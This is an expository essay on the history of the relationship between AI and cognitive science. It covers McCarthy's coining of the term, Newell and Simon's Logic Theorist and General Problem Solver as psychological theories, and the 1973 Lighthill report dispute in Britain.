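# Why cognitive scientists keep their distance from the label "artificial intelligence"

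## What the names artificial intelligence, cognitive science and cognitive modelling mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and building of machines that do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. Cognitive science combines psychology, linguistics, AI, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology to study the mind. Both fields took shape from the mid-1950s, partly around the same computer programs. Yet many researchers who use computers to study human thought call their work cognitive modelling rather than AI. To them, a cognitive model is a program or set of equations that they propose as a theory of how people do a task and test against data from people doing it.

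The distance between AI and cognitive science is easy to overstate. In *History and core themes*, Abrahamsen and Bechtel count AI among the founding disciplines of cognitive science, alongside cognitive psychology and linguistics. Several founders of cognitive science also welcomed AI. This narrows the question to who avoided the label, when, and what they took it to mean. "AI" can refer to a research field, a style of program within it, or a claim about what the mind is, and people have rejected one of these while accepting the others.

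### The same sum as engineering and as psychology

Suppose the task is to add 47 and 38 without paper. An engineer who wants a machine to do this needs it to produce 85 quickly and every time. It doesn't matter to the engineer if the machine stores the numbers in binary and uses circuits unlike anything in a brain.

A psychologist who writes a program for the same sum has a harder problem, because the answer 85 reveals almost nothing about how a person got there. Some people add 7 and 8, keep the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Others add 40 and 30 first, then add 15 to 70. Others round 38 up to 40, reach 87 and take 2 away. These methods require people to hold different numbers in memory, and they lead to different mistakes. Someone who forgets the carry will say 75, while someone who rounds up and then corrects in the wrong direction will say 89. A program that carries digits is therefore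 a theory about people who carry digits. The psychologist can test it by checking whether people take longer on sums that need a carry, whether their mistakes include answers like 75, and whether they mention carrying when they think aloud. A program that never made a mistake would calculate well but would be an incomplete model of people who do make mistakes.

Thompson (2009) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* that "AI is about machines, CogSci is about people." His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He argues that even if Deep Blue is a successful artificial intelligence, it fails as an explanation of how people play chess, because its mechanisms are clearly not those of a grandmaster.

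The line is useful, but it makes it easy to equate AI with engineering, which John McCarthy, the mathematician who named the field, did not do. His *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) defined AI as "the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from applications", and apart from how humans or animals realise those mechanisms. On this definition, a researcher could study addition by asking how many steps any method must take, or how much any adder must store, without building a product or testing schoolchildren. Thompson also rejects the suggestion that AI is just "cognitive engineering". He cites as real science Judea Pearl's work on heuristic search (finding a solution without trying every possibility) and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's work on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network.

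### Symbolic AI and GOFAI

Much of the later quarrel concerned programs that apply rules to symbols. Abrahamsen and Bechtel define a symbol as a discrete form that stands for something else, such as the word "stop" or a stop sign. A rule specifies operations on symbols, such as copying, deleting, comparing or replacing them. The rules respond to the form of the symbols, not to what they represent. For example, the central rule of the digit-carrying program might be "if a column comes to more than nine, write the last digit and add one to the next column". It works the same way whether the digits count sheep or dollars.

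Symbolic AI is the part of AI that builds programs which reason by applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. AI has always included other approaches. Abrahamsen and Bechtel write that by the late 1950s, pioneers in psychology and linguistics were also taking the symbolic approach, in models of human information processing and in Noam Chomsky's grammars. Objections to symbols and rules therefore also applied to much of cognitive science.

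In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, the philosopher John Haugeland called the approach "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI. He used the term for two claims about minds. The first is that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, sometimes unconsciously. The second is that this capacity for reasonable thought is a faculty for automatically manipulating internal symbols. GOFAI is therefore narrower than symbolic AI. For example, a program that applies a few hundred rules to recommend a drug is symbolic AI, but it is not GOFAI if nobody offers it as an account of a doctor's mind.

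Haugeland explained the "old-fashioned" part to Costas Pagondiotis in a 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He said the programme had dominated AI, cognitive psychology and even linguistics for about a quarter of a century, but its dominance had begun to weaken by the mid-1980s. Many younger scientists were turning to connectionism, which explains cognition by networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. The name GOFAI therefore referred from the start to the AI of a particular period, and a researcher who rejects GOFAI may be content with another kind of AI.

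Commenting on Haugeland's book, McCarthy (1987) objected to its psychology. He denied that GOFAI rests on the theory that intelligence is computation, a claim vague enough to make him nervous, and said the theory is that computation can produce intelligent behaviour. He left psychologists and physiologists to determine how far human intelligence works digitally, noting that hormones might intervene in thought in an analog way. He also suspected Haugeland of treating AI as biology rather than computer science. McCarthy's reply describes his own programme well enough, but it is a much poorer fit for the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, who offered their programs as theories of how people think. Haugeland's term describes a position that some leading AI researchers held and others did not need.

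### How the field got its name

McCarthy described the origin of the name in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). In the early 1950s he and Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, were collecting papers for a volume on machines and thought. Shannon wanted a modest title to avoid seeming arrogant, which ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. The book appeared in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and when he named a summer research project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", so he chose "artificial intelligence". He vaguely remembered seeing or hearing the phrase before, but nobody had found an earlier use.

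The project was a proposed two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. The typescript of *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* is dated 31 August 1955 and bears the names of McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Shannon. Shannon had kept this sort of phrase off the book, but he put his name to it here. The four proposed to work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it".

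McCarthy and colleagues described a broad field of study in the 1955 proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence". Besides language, abstraction and self-improvement, they listed "neuron nets" and asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Rochester's biographical note mentions an interest in using computers to test theories in neurophysiology, which is close to cognitive modelling. The proposal doesn't support the later habit of using "AI" only for rule-following programs or only for engineering.

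McCarthy warned that he was writing from memory, without documents or interviews. The proposal supports his order of events, since it describes the volume with Shannon as forthcoming. Newell, speaking to Arthur Norberg in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), also said that McCarthy made up the name partly out of frustration with Shannon, but added that he knew the story only from McCarthy.

By McCarthy's account, the Dartmouth meeting achieved little scientifically. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what the organisers had asked for. Most people came for short stays that only partly overlapped, and there was no real joint work. He credited the meeting with giving the subject a name, and with it a public goal. When he and Minsky proposed an artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT in 1958, they met enthusiasm rather than incomprehension. But according to the preface of *Artificial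 Intelligence* (1988), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, critics resented the assumptions about knowledge implicit in the name, although it had also helped to create a self-conscious community of researchers.

### The other names used at Carnegie

Newell and Simon came to Dartmouth with the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs of theorems in logic. They had written it with the programmer Cliff Shaw. As McCarthy remembered it, the only other participant with results from a working program was Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers. Newell and Simon called their subject "complex information processing" and kept using that name for some years after the meeting.

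Newell and Simon may have kept their own name for their work partly because they were psychologists refusing an engineers' label. Newell had joined the American Psychological Association in 1952, and he told Norberg that he and Simon always had "the psychology uppermost". But he qualified the remark at once, because they worked in a business school and also applied their methods to management problems there. They called that work "heuristic programming", which Newell described as an alternative name for artificial intelligence. They apparently chose a name to suit the work and the audience. Newell also recalled that they were "fairly offish" about Dartmouth, partly because they had already done something, and that the meeting made no big impression on him. They had their own research path and a name for it before anyone offered them another. That is at least as good an explanation for their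 keeping the name as any principled objection to the words "artificial intelligence".

McCarthy wrote that the organisations that held out longest against the name "artificial intelligence" did not contribute much to the subject. He can hardly have meant Carnegie, since in the same text he credits Newell and Simon with the first continuous work in the field and calls Newell its first computer-based professional.

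Simon objected mildly to the phrase "artificial intelligence". In a footnote in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) disclaimed responsibility for it and said he thought someone had coined it "right on the Charles River, at MIT". That guess was wrong, since McCarthy, who coined it, was at Dartmouth. Simon's own group preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes". He disliked the ordinary meaning of "artificial", for which his dictionary gave the synonyms "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up", and he had to ask his readers to take it to mean only "man-made". But he conceded that "simulation" was no better, because the same dictionary defined "simulate" as to counterfeit or pretend. He concluded that the phrase was here to stay and that it might be easier to cleanse it than to do without it. Newell went further and wrote in 1984 that he liked the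 name.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman divided the main body of their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought* into two parts, "Artificial Intelligence" and "Simulation of Cognitive Processes". Newell and Simon appear in both. Their work on the Logic Theorist is in the first, and their General Problem Solver, which they presented as a simulation of human thought, is in the second. In 1963, then, the division separated programs by purpose and did not yet separate researchers into two groups.

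### What avoiding the label can mean

The claim that cognitive scientists avoid the term AI can mean that they refuse it as a name for their own field, that they refuse to call programs intelligent, or that they leave AI to engineers. How far each of these happened is a separate question, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Refusing to call one's own work "artificial intelligence" is the easiest form of distance to document, because it appears in titles, footnotes and department names. Newell and Simon refused the name in the 1950s. Their case shows that the refusal need not imply much intellectual distance, since they thought they were working on the same problems as McCarthy and Minsky and read everything the two produced. Simon's complaint was about how the dictionary defined "artificial".

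A researcher can use the name AI freely and still refuse to call programs intelligent, so the name is not a reliable guide to what someone thinks of machines. Haugeland put "artificial intelligence" on the cover of a book, but he told Pagondiotis that computers cannot take responsibility, by which he meant judging for oneself whether an instruction is right to follow. He regarded that capacity as the deepest essence of humanity. Simon, by contrast, disliked the phrase but believed that symbol-manipulating programs could reach human-level intelligence and that people think by similar means.

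Cognitive scientists who leave AI to engineers may not be criticising it. Thompson says that he grew up intellectually in cognitive science and is still interested in explaining human intelligence, but he doesn't complain about people who build machines. This is a division of labour, and he thinks the boundary has always been porous. However, the division leaves out researchers who study what any reasoning system must do, whether person or machine, because they are neither building a product nor modelling a human being. McCarthy wanted the name "artificial intelligence" for that work.

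## How symbolic programs were used as theories of human thought

Newell, Shaw and Simon thought psychology could use programs the way physics uses differential equations. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they proposed that a psychologist explains a piece of behaviour by specifying a program that generates it from elementary steps, such as reading, storing and comparing symbols. Researchers can then run the program, compare its behaviour with a person's, and change the program where the two differ. They were not comparing computers with brains, or relays with synapses. They thought psychologists could have written such programs even if nobody had invented the computer, which just made it practical to find out what such a theory predicted.

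A theory stated in words can contain a gap that nobody notices until someone tries to run it as a program. Cordeschi (2007) gives an example in *AI Turns Fifty*. In 1955, Rochester, one of the four people behind the Dartmouth proposal, reported on a simulation of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of learning. Hebb had proposed that neurons that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections and so form groups. In the simulation, the groups did not form. One of Hebb's students revised the theory, and further simulations went better. Newell and Simon also ran and revised their theories, but wrote them in terms of goals and symbols rather than neurons.

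### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist finds proofs in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", mostly by working backwards from the expression it has to prove. Suppose the expression is "p implies p", and the program has stored the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". It first looks for a stored expression that it can turn into "p implies p" by substituting one term for another, and finds none. It then looks for something that would imply the whole expression. But that leaves it to prove "p" alone, which is impossible, since p can be any statement, true or false. Finally it tries to build a chain. The theorem leads from p to "p or p", so the program looks for a step from "p or p" back to p, and finds it in the axiom.

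Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. They kept to the book's order and let the program store each theorem it proved for later use. It proved 38 of them, about half of those in under a minute each. The order mattered because the program could use earlier theorems to prove later ones. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed with only the axioms. Given the axioms and one earlier theorem as a hint, it took fifteen minutes.

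People also do better with hints and with problems in a helpful order, and Newell and colleagues counted this in their theory's favour. This is weak evidence, because the order of problems will affect any program that stores and reuses its results. They had designed the program to prove theorems, without fitting it to human data, and warned that many of its details would not correspond to anything in people.

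Their argument about search was better. The main alternative they had devised was to try every possible proof, which would have taken hundreds or thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The program succeeded because its heuristics, or rules of thumb, made the search selective. Human thinkers are far slower than computers, so they must be selective too. Even so, Simon and Newell called the evidence that the program worked as people do "slender" in *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article that shares its title with their 1972 book. The program had shown that a few simple processes are enough to prove theorems, but not whether people use them.

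### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which the group developed from 1957, separates a general method from the facts about a particular task. The researcher has to describe the task's possible situations, called states, and specify the start and the goal. The researcher also lists the operators, which are actions that turn one state into another, and the conditions under which each applies. Finally, GPS needs a table that links each kind of difference between two states to an operator that can reduce it.

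GPS uses a method called means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks out an important difference, and looks up an operator that reduces it. If the operator's conditions hold, GPS applies the operator and compares again. If they don't, GPS sets up a subgoal of reaching a state in which they do, and works on that subgoal in the same way.

A puzzle about a monkey shows how subgoals build up. The monkey stands at the door of a room. Bananas hang out of reach from the middle of the ceiling, and a box sits by the window. This table lists the differences from most to least important.

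| Difference | Operator | Conditions for using it |
|---|---|---|
| The monkey does not have the bananas | Grab the bananas | The box is under the bananas and the monkey is on the box |
| The box is in the wrong place | Push the box | The monkey is on the floor beside the box |
| The monkey is in the wrong place | Walk | The monkey is on the floor |
| The monkey is on the floor and should be on the box | Climb the box | The monkey is beside the box |

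1. GPS compares the start with the goal. The monkey does not have the bananas, so the table gives "grab". The conditions for grabbing do not hold, and GPS sets up a subgoal: the box under the bananas, with the monkey on it.
2. The current state differs from this subgoal in two ways, since the box is by the window and the monkey is on the floor. GPS takes the difference that is higher in the table, the position of the box, and finds "push". The monkey is not beside the box, so GPS sets up a further subgoal of getting it there.
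3. The monkey is in the wrong place, and the table gives "walk". The monkey is on the floor, so the operator applies, and the monkey walks to the window.
4. The conditions for pushing now hold. The monkey pushes the box to the middle of the room.
5. GPS returns to the subgoal from step 1. The only difference left is that the monkey is on the floor. The table gives "climb", its condition holds, and the monkey climbs the box.
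6. The conditions for grabbing now hold. The monkey takes the bananas, GPS finds no remaining difference, and it stops.

The monkey walks, pushes, climbs and grabs, but GPS selected "grab" first and worked back from it. The order of the table also matters. If GPS had first dealt with the monkey being on the floor, the monkey would have gone to the window and climbed the box there. None of the four operators could then have brought the monkey down to push the box, and GPS would have had to return to an earlier state.

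The method also applies to problems that don't involve monkeys. In a logic problem, the states are expressions, the operators are rules for rewriting them, and a difference might be a missing letter or an "or" in place of an "and".

### Comparing GPS with people who think aloud

To test GPS as a theory, Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud as they worked, and compared the transcript, or protocol, with the program's steps. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) reproduces the instructions from one of these experiments. Subjects had to talk the whole time and say whatever was on their minds, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant, impolitic, or indiscreet". If they fell silent, the experimenter asked them to talk.

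Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, divides the analysis of a protocol into four steps. The researcher first works out how the person represents the problem, including the goal and the moves the person considers. Newell and Simon called this representation the problem space. The researcher then translates the person's remarks, in order, into a path through that space. Next, the researcher looks for rules that would produce the path, by asking what was common to the situations in which the person made a particular move. Finally, the researcher turns the rules into a program and runs it to check that it solves the problem by the same path.

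*GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (Newell and Simon, 1961) compared how an engineering student and the program GPS worked on the same problem. The student had to turn one string of symbols into another by applying twelve rewriting rules, without knowing that the strings were expressions in logic. The student and GPS began in much the same way. Both considered a rule that keeps only half of an expression, but rejected it because it would lose a letter that the answer needed. Both then rewrote the "if-then" parts so that another rule would fit, and found that one sign was wrong.

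There were also mismatches. The student rewrote both halves of the expression at once, while GPS took them one at a time. This difference was small, but the student then remarked that it would have been better to rewrite only the left half, and went back to do that. GPS had no mechanism for reconsidering an earlier choice in this way.

People and GPS also differed in how they planned. Simon and Newell report that people working on logic problems often made a rough plan first, ignoring details such as which connective an expression contained. A version of GPS could also plan this way, but it kept the plan sharply separate from the full expressions. People moved back and forth between the two without treating them as separate problems.

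GPS matched human behaviour less well on some other tasks. Ohlsson cites James Greeno's 1974 study of a puzzle in which two groups of travellers have to cross a river in a small boat, and one group must never outnumber the other on either bank. People solved it in short runs of forward moves, and Greeno did not find the stack of subgoals that GPS would produce. The puzzle is awkward for means-ends analysis because at one point two travellers have to return to the starting bank, which increases the difference from the goal. By 1971 Simon and Newell regarded means-ends analysis as a special case of a more general theory, that people search a problem space selectively, using whatever information it offers about where to look.

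### Cryptarithmetic and production rules

Most of Newell and Simon's book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) concerns three tasks: chess, logic and cryptarithmetic. In cryptarithmetic, letters stand for digits in a sum, and the solver has to work out which digit each letter stands for. The best-known example is DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5.

There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters. Simon and Newell calculated that someone who tried five a minute would need about a month, but many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. They do it by working on the columns that leave the fewest possibilities. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 gives T = 0 and carries 1. In the fifth column from the right, O + E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9. Since T is 0, E is 9. In the third column from the right, A + A must then produce 9, so there must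 be a carried 1 and A is 4. The second column from the right makes R odd, and the leftmost column makes it larger than 5. Since E is 9, R must be 7, which gives L = 8 and G = 1. Only N, B and O remain, and the digits left for them are 6, 3 and 2.

People who solve the puzzle find the digits in roughly this order, and so does a program that always turns to the most constrained column. Simon and Newell took this as evidence that people work on one thing at a time with a small short-term memory, because the method needs very little trial and error and leaves little to remember. But they acknowledged that one learns more from the protocols about the puzzle than about the person. Any solver that keeps trial and error to a minimum will follow this order because of the arithmetic, so the match cannot show that person and program have much else in common. Simon and Newell drew only a few general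 conclusions about human cognition from such tasks and from simpler memory experiments, including that people need about five or ten seconds to store a symbol in long-term memory.

To explain an individual's choices in more detail, Newell and Simon used production rules. A production rule pairs a condition with an action, and a production system is an ordered list of these rules. The system goes down the list to the first rule whose condition fits what it currently knows, carries out the action, and starts again. Waterman and Newell give some of the rules for a person known as Subject 3. Three of them, in plain English, are:

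1. If a letter has just received a value, find a column with that letter in it and work out what follows.
2. If the goal is to find the value of a particular letter, find a column with that letter in it and work out what follows.
3. If the goal is to find the values of all the letters, choose one and make its value the goal.

At the start, D is 5, so rule 1 applies and leads to the rightmost column, which gives T = 0 and a carried 1. Rule 1 then applies to T, but no other column contains a T. Rule 2 does not apply because there is no goal yet for a particular letter, so rule 3 applies and makes R the goal. Rule 2 now applies and leads to the second column from the right, where L + L plus the carried 1 makes R, so R must be odd.

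In the transcript, Subject 3 follows this route aloud, concluding that T is zero, looking for another T, finding none, turning to the other letters and working out that R is odd. But the subject went through the second column twice, and these three rules produce only one pass. Waterman and Newell note that the model needs further rules to recognise when a step needs repeating.

By Ohlsson's count, Newell and Simon spent 95 pages of their book on Subject 3's 20 minutes of talk. They and their followers judged a model partly by the proportion of the person's steps that its rules covered, and partly by the number of rules relative to the number of situations. The second measure was needed because a model with a separate rule for every step would fit perfectly without explaining anything.

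### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) turned the idea behind these programs into a general claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine, such as an ordinary programmed computer, that holds structures made of symbols and can create, copy, change and erase them. The hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Müller (2011), in *Interaction and Resistance*, quotes the accompanying definitions, which show that "necessary" and "sufficient" are quite different claims.

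The sufficiency claim is that people can organise any large enough symbol system so that it shows general intelligence. Working programs support it, including early ones such as the Logic Theorist and GPS. The claim is hard to refute because, when a program fails, its defenders can reply that the program was too small or badly organised.

The necessity claim is that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. A single generally intelligent system of another kind would refute it. People have general intelligence, so the claim implies that human minds are symbol systems. Successful programs cannot establish this, because people might do the same tasks without symbols. The evidence has to come from studying people, as in the work on protocols.

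McCarthy's view that computation can produce intelligent behaviour requires only something like the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. An engineer who accepts only that claim can ignore psychology. Someone who also thinks symbol systems are necessary for intelligence has more trouble separating AI from psychology, because people and intelligent machines are then the same kind of system, and a discovery about how symbol systems solve problems might apply to both. Müller concludes that, on this understanding, cognitive science and AI are two sides of the same coin.

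Newell and Simon's work fitted this picture. Their Turing Award citation credited them with contributions to both AI and psychology. Feigenbaum reports in *Allen Newell* that, in a 1991 lecture, Newell called understanding the mind his main desire and engineering intelligent artefacts a secondary one. Waterman and Newell even treated protocol analysis as a problem for AI. Their program PAS-I took a transcript that someone had already divided into phrases, picked out the statements about letters and digits, and inferred how the subject's knowledge had changed. The researchers were using AI to collect evidence about people, which they could use to test a program as a theory.

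But the hypothesis does not imply that people and machines use the same methods, and in chess they did not. Chess players tend to follow one line of moves until they can judge the resulting position, then return to the starting position and try another. Simon and Newell describe a program called MATER that looked for checkmating combinations by keeping a list of the positions it had reached and always continuing from the most promising one. This appeared to be a good deal more efficient, but people do not have enough short-term memory to do it, so MATER was a worse theory of human players than a program that searched as they do.

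As Cordeschi recounts, Simon had already distinguished "artificial intelligence" from simulation meant to explain the mind in 1961. He described the goal of artificial intelligence as building machines that imitate human processes only when this is the most efficient way to do the job. In their simulations of the mind, he and Newell left out abilities that people lack, such as very rapid arithmetic.

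### Objections from psychologists

Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle attacked the idea that manipulating symbols could amount to thinking. Psychologists were more immediately concerned with whether the evidence supported the models.

Many distrusted what people say about their own thoughts. Newell and colleagues replied in 1958 that thinking aloud is behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, and differs from theorising about how one's mind works. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot report what caused their judgments and offer plausible guesses instead. K. Anders Ericsson and Simon answered in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that voicing thoughts already in mind may slow people down but does not change how they think, whereas having to explain their reasons may lead them to change what they are doing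 or make something up. They accepted that such reports are incomplete, because some processes are too automatic to report. This is a good defence of a remark like "I'm carrying a 1", but it does not support a subject's explanation of why a particular column seemed promising.

Someone has to interpret even a reliable remark, and a researcher with a model in mind may read the model's predictions into it. Waterman and Newell hoped that their program PAS-I would make the analysis more objective by applying fixed rules. But it handled only cryptarithmetic, and it couldn't analyze some of Subject 3's more complicated sentences.

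Ulric Neisser, who helped found cognitive psychology, raised a broader objection in *The Imitation of Man by Machine* (1963). He wrote that human thinking grows out of a person's development, never entirely loses its connection with emotion, and serves many motives at once, and that programs had none of these features. Simon responded in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that a system with many needs that does one thing at a time must have some way to interrupt itself when something urgent comes up, and that emotion does this for people. This gave emotion a place in the theory, but GPS still had no emotions, and Simon's proposal about the purpose of emotion was far from a model that psychologists could test against a protocol.

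The critics were largely right about the limits of learning in the early programs. The Logic Theorist stored the theorems it proved and remembered which subproblems it had already tried, but Newell and colleagues conceded that it could not acquire new methods. Production systems offered a way to model such learning because they can gain a rule without changes to the others, whereas removing one part of an ordinary program may stop the whole program from working. For instance, a chess player who learns to notice an open file could add a rule with that as its condition. John Anderson, the psychologist who developed the ACT-R architecture, later took up this idea and argued that people acquire complex skills by learning separate rules (Anderson, 1993).

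Critics also complained that the theory began too late, after the researcher had worked out the person's problem space. A puzzle from Simon and Newell shows how much this leaves out. A tennis club holds a knockout tournament for 109 players and wants a draw that needs as few matches as possible. Anyone who starts to compare possible draws faces a hopeless search. But each match eliminates one player and the tournament has to eliminate 108, so every draw needs 108 matches. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the right way to see the problem. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only fragmentary answers about how people do this. They pointed to two doctoral students' programs, one that could play a card or board game from its written rules and one that learned to take aptitude tests from worked examples. These showed that a program could construct a problem space, but not that people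 do it the same way.

The small number of subjects was the hardest problem to overcome. Ohlsson, who used the method himself, estimates that analysing a single solution to a single problem could take 10 to 30 hours. More subjects would not have helped much, because people solved the same problem in qualitatively different ways, and there is no obvious way to average two strategies. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged in their 1984 book on protocols that these differences make it difficult for one computer model to account for many people in detail. Ohlsson is more critical and thinks that fitting a program to every step one person takes means fitting a theory to largely meaningless variation.

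GPS needed a new table of differences for each task, and people often used other strategies, so it was not the universal strategy it had seemed to be. Newell and Simon then looked for generality in the memory and control mechanisms that carry out strategies, which may be the same in everyone even if strategies vary without limit. Newell made these fixed mechanisms, called the cognitive architecture, the centre of his later work. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how he tried to overcome the inflexibility of the early models, ending with a system called Soar. Ohlsson considers the move a success because it led to several serious theories of the architecture, but adds that it drew researchers away from studying how people solve difficult problems.

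## The British dispute of 1973 and the naming of cognitive science

Newell and Simon could present the same program as AI to one audience and as psychology to another, but a dispute over research money made that harder in Britain. The Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities, paid for AI out of its engineering budget, as part of computer science. In the early 1970s its chairman asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. Lighthill concluded that AI was two subjects, one belonging to engineering and the other to biology and psychology, with little of value in between. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, wrote one of the published replies, in which he used the phrase "cognitive science".

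### Why the Council wanted a report

The two main British centres for AI were Edinburgh and Sussex. According to the University of Edinburgh, Donald Michie ran an Experimental Programming Unit there from January 1965, and a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception followed in October 1966. Michie persuaded two Cambridge scientists to join him, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, then a professor of theoretical chemistry. Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that Longuet-Higgins changed subject because he was interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information. He saw computers as tools for studying this, and at Edinburgh he worked on programs that could deal with music and the meaning of English sentences. Michie was more interested in designing intelligent systems in general.

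The department did not stay together for long. Gregory, who had handled much of its routine administration, left for Bristol in 1970. The others disagreed over who should take on that work and competed for computer equipment, and the university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group a department of its own. All of this friction began before Lighthill wrote about AI, and some of it was unrelated to the purpose of AI.

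Meanwhile the Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, from mathematicians, engineers and biologists. Edinburgh was also pressing it to buy a DEC-10, the expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for advice. Lighthill was famous for his work on the motion of fluids and had never worked on AI. He spent two months reading the literature and consulting people in and around the field.

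Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses Lighthill's papers to argue that the report was less independent than it appeared, because the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Bushell calls the steer quite strong and suggests that the Council was worried about the cost of American machines. But Agar also finds that Lighthill had his own motive, having held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill was therefore likely to write a sceptical report on basic AI research without much prompting.

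Michie (1990) complains in *Lighthill 17 years on* that the Council already had a policy. In 1972 it had endorsed a review by its own Computing Science Committee, which singled out machine intelligence for more support. By his account, Flowers, the Council's chairman, commissioned Lighthill's report privately, and it displaced the official plan. Michie is not a neutral witness, because his department stood to gain from that plan. But Lighthill also says in his introduction that the decision to commission the report was the chairman's.

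### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the Council published it the next year with four comments. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole volume. Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "Advanced Automation" | To replace people with machines for a particular job | Reading handwriting, assembling products, working out chemical structures | By the standards of ordinary engineering |
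| B, "Building Robots", also the "bridge" | To imitate human abilities without doing a useful job | Playing chess, stacking blocks, solving puzzles | By what it contributes to A and C |
| C, "Computer-based" research on the central nervous system | To explain how people and animals see, remember, learn and use language | Models of the cerebellum, of visual memory, of language use | By comparison with biological and psychological data |

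Two of these names are misleading. Lighthill counted programs as robots, so a chess program could be a robot even though it had no body. Category C covered a good deal of psychology, including theories of memory and language that didn't draw on facts about neurons. It could therefore include the kind of model that Newell and Simon tested against what people said while thinking aloud.

Lighthill found respectable achievements in A and C, though fewer than researchers had hoped for. His criticism of B rested largely on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, it faces a hundred possible sequences of two steps and a million of six. Programs coped with this only when programmers gave them a great deal of knowledge about the particular task. Chess programs, for instance, relied on formulas that people had worked out for judging positions, and they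 still played no better than an experienced amateur at a county club. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

He wrote that if AI consisted only of A and C, they would be distinct enough "to warrant completely separate treatment" in funding and in university departments. He thought that only B could hold the field together and that B was failing, so he predicted something close to "fission" over the next 25 years. Robots with practical uses would go to the engineers, and programs that modelled human performance would go to psychology and neurobiology.

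The scheme made it hard for B to succeed because Lighthill could credit its best results to A or C, as he did with Terry Winograd's work. Winograd had written a program at MIT that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It accepted commands to move them, queried commands that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill admired the work and agreed that one could properly call the program a robot. But he decided that its main contribution was to the study of human language, which belonged to C. Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, objected that Winograd had relied on ten years of earlier work in B, including the programming languages he used.

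Lighthill may have taken his scheme from Michie, the man it hurt most. Agar found that Michie had drawn almost the same map in a 1964 survey for the Council, and he thinks the likeness is too close to be a coincidence. Michie's map was shaped like a dumbbell, with automation and advanced computer science at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge labelled with a question mark between them. Michie saw the bridge as a channel of communication, while Lighthill asked whether it was worth funding.

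### The argument over category B

Few people objected to supporting automation or models of the mind. The dispute was over whether anything else counted as a science. Sutherland kept the letter B but made it stand for "basic". Researchers in B, he wrote, investigate what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and look for general principles. An engineer who wants to land an aircraft automatically needs only a fairly simple system that follows a radio beam, and would waste money on one with a pilot's intelligence. A psychologist's model has to reproduce human limitations and errors. Sutherland thought someone studying intelligence in general could ignore both constraints.

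As a psychologist, Sutherland also had a practical reason to defend B. He thought psychology had taken more from it than from the conventional mathematical models of the previous 20 years, most of which he called useless. For example, psychologists had borrowed semantic networks, in which a program stores knowledge as links between concepts. Sutherland feared that if the Council stopped paying for B, nobody would be left to train the people who might later build models of the mind. But he judged that much British work was about seven years behind that of the leading American laboratories.

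Michie called the missing subject "Intelligence Theory", by which he meant the design principles of intelligent systems wherever they occur. He compared robots to wind tunnels. Aircraft designers and people who study bird flight both draw on aerodynamics, and a wind tunnel is equipment for testing ideas in aerodynamics. Calling the subject "building robots" was therefore like calling aerodynamics "building wind tunnels". The analogy is good, but it assumes that AI had a theory comparable to aerodynamics, and Michie admitted that the theory was still primitive.

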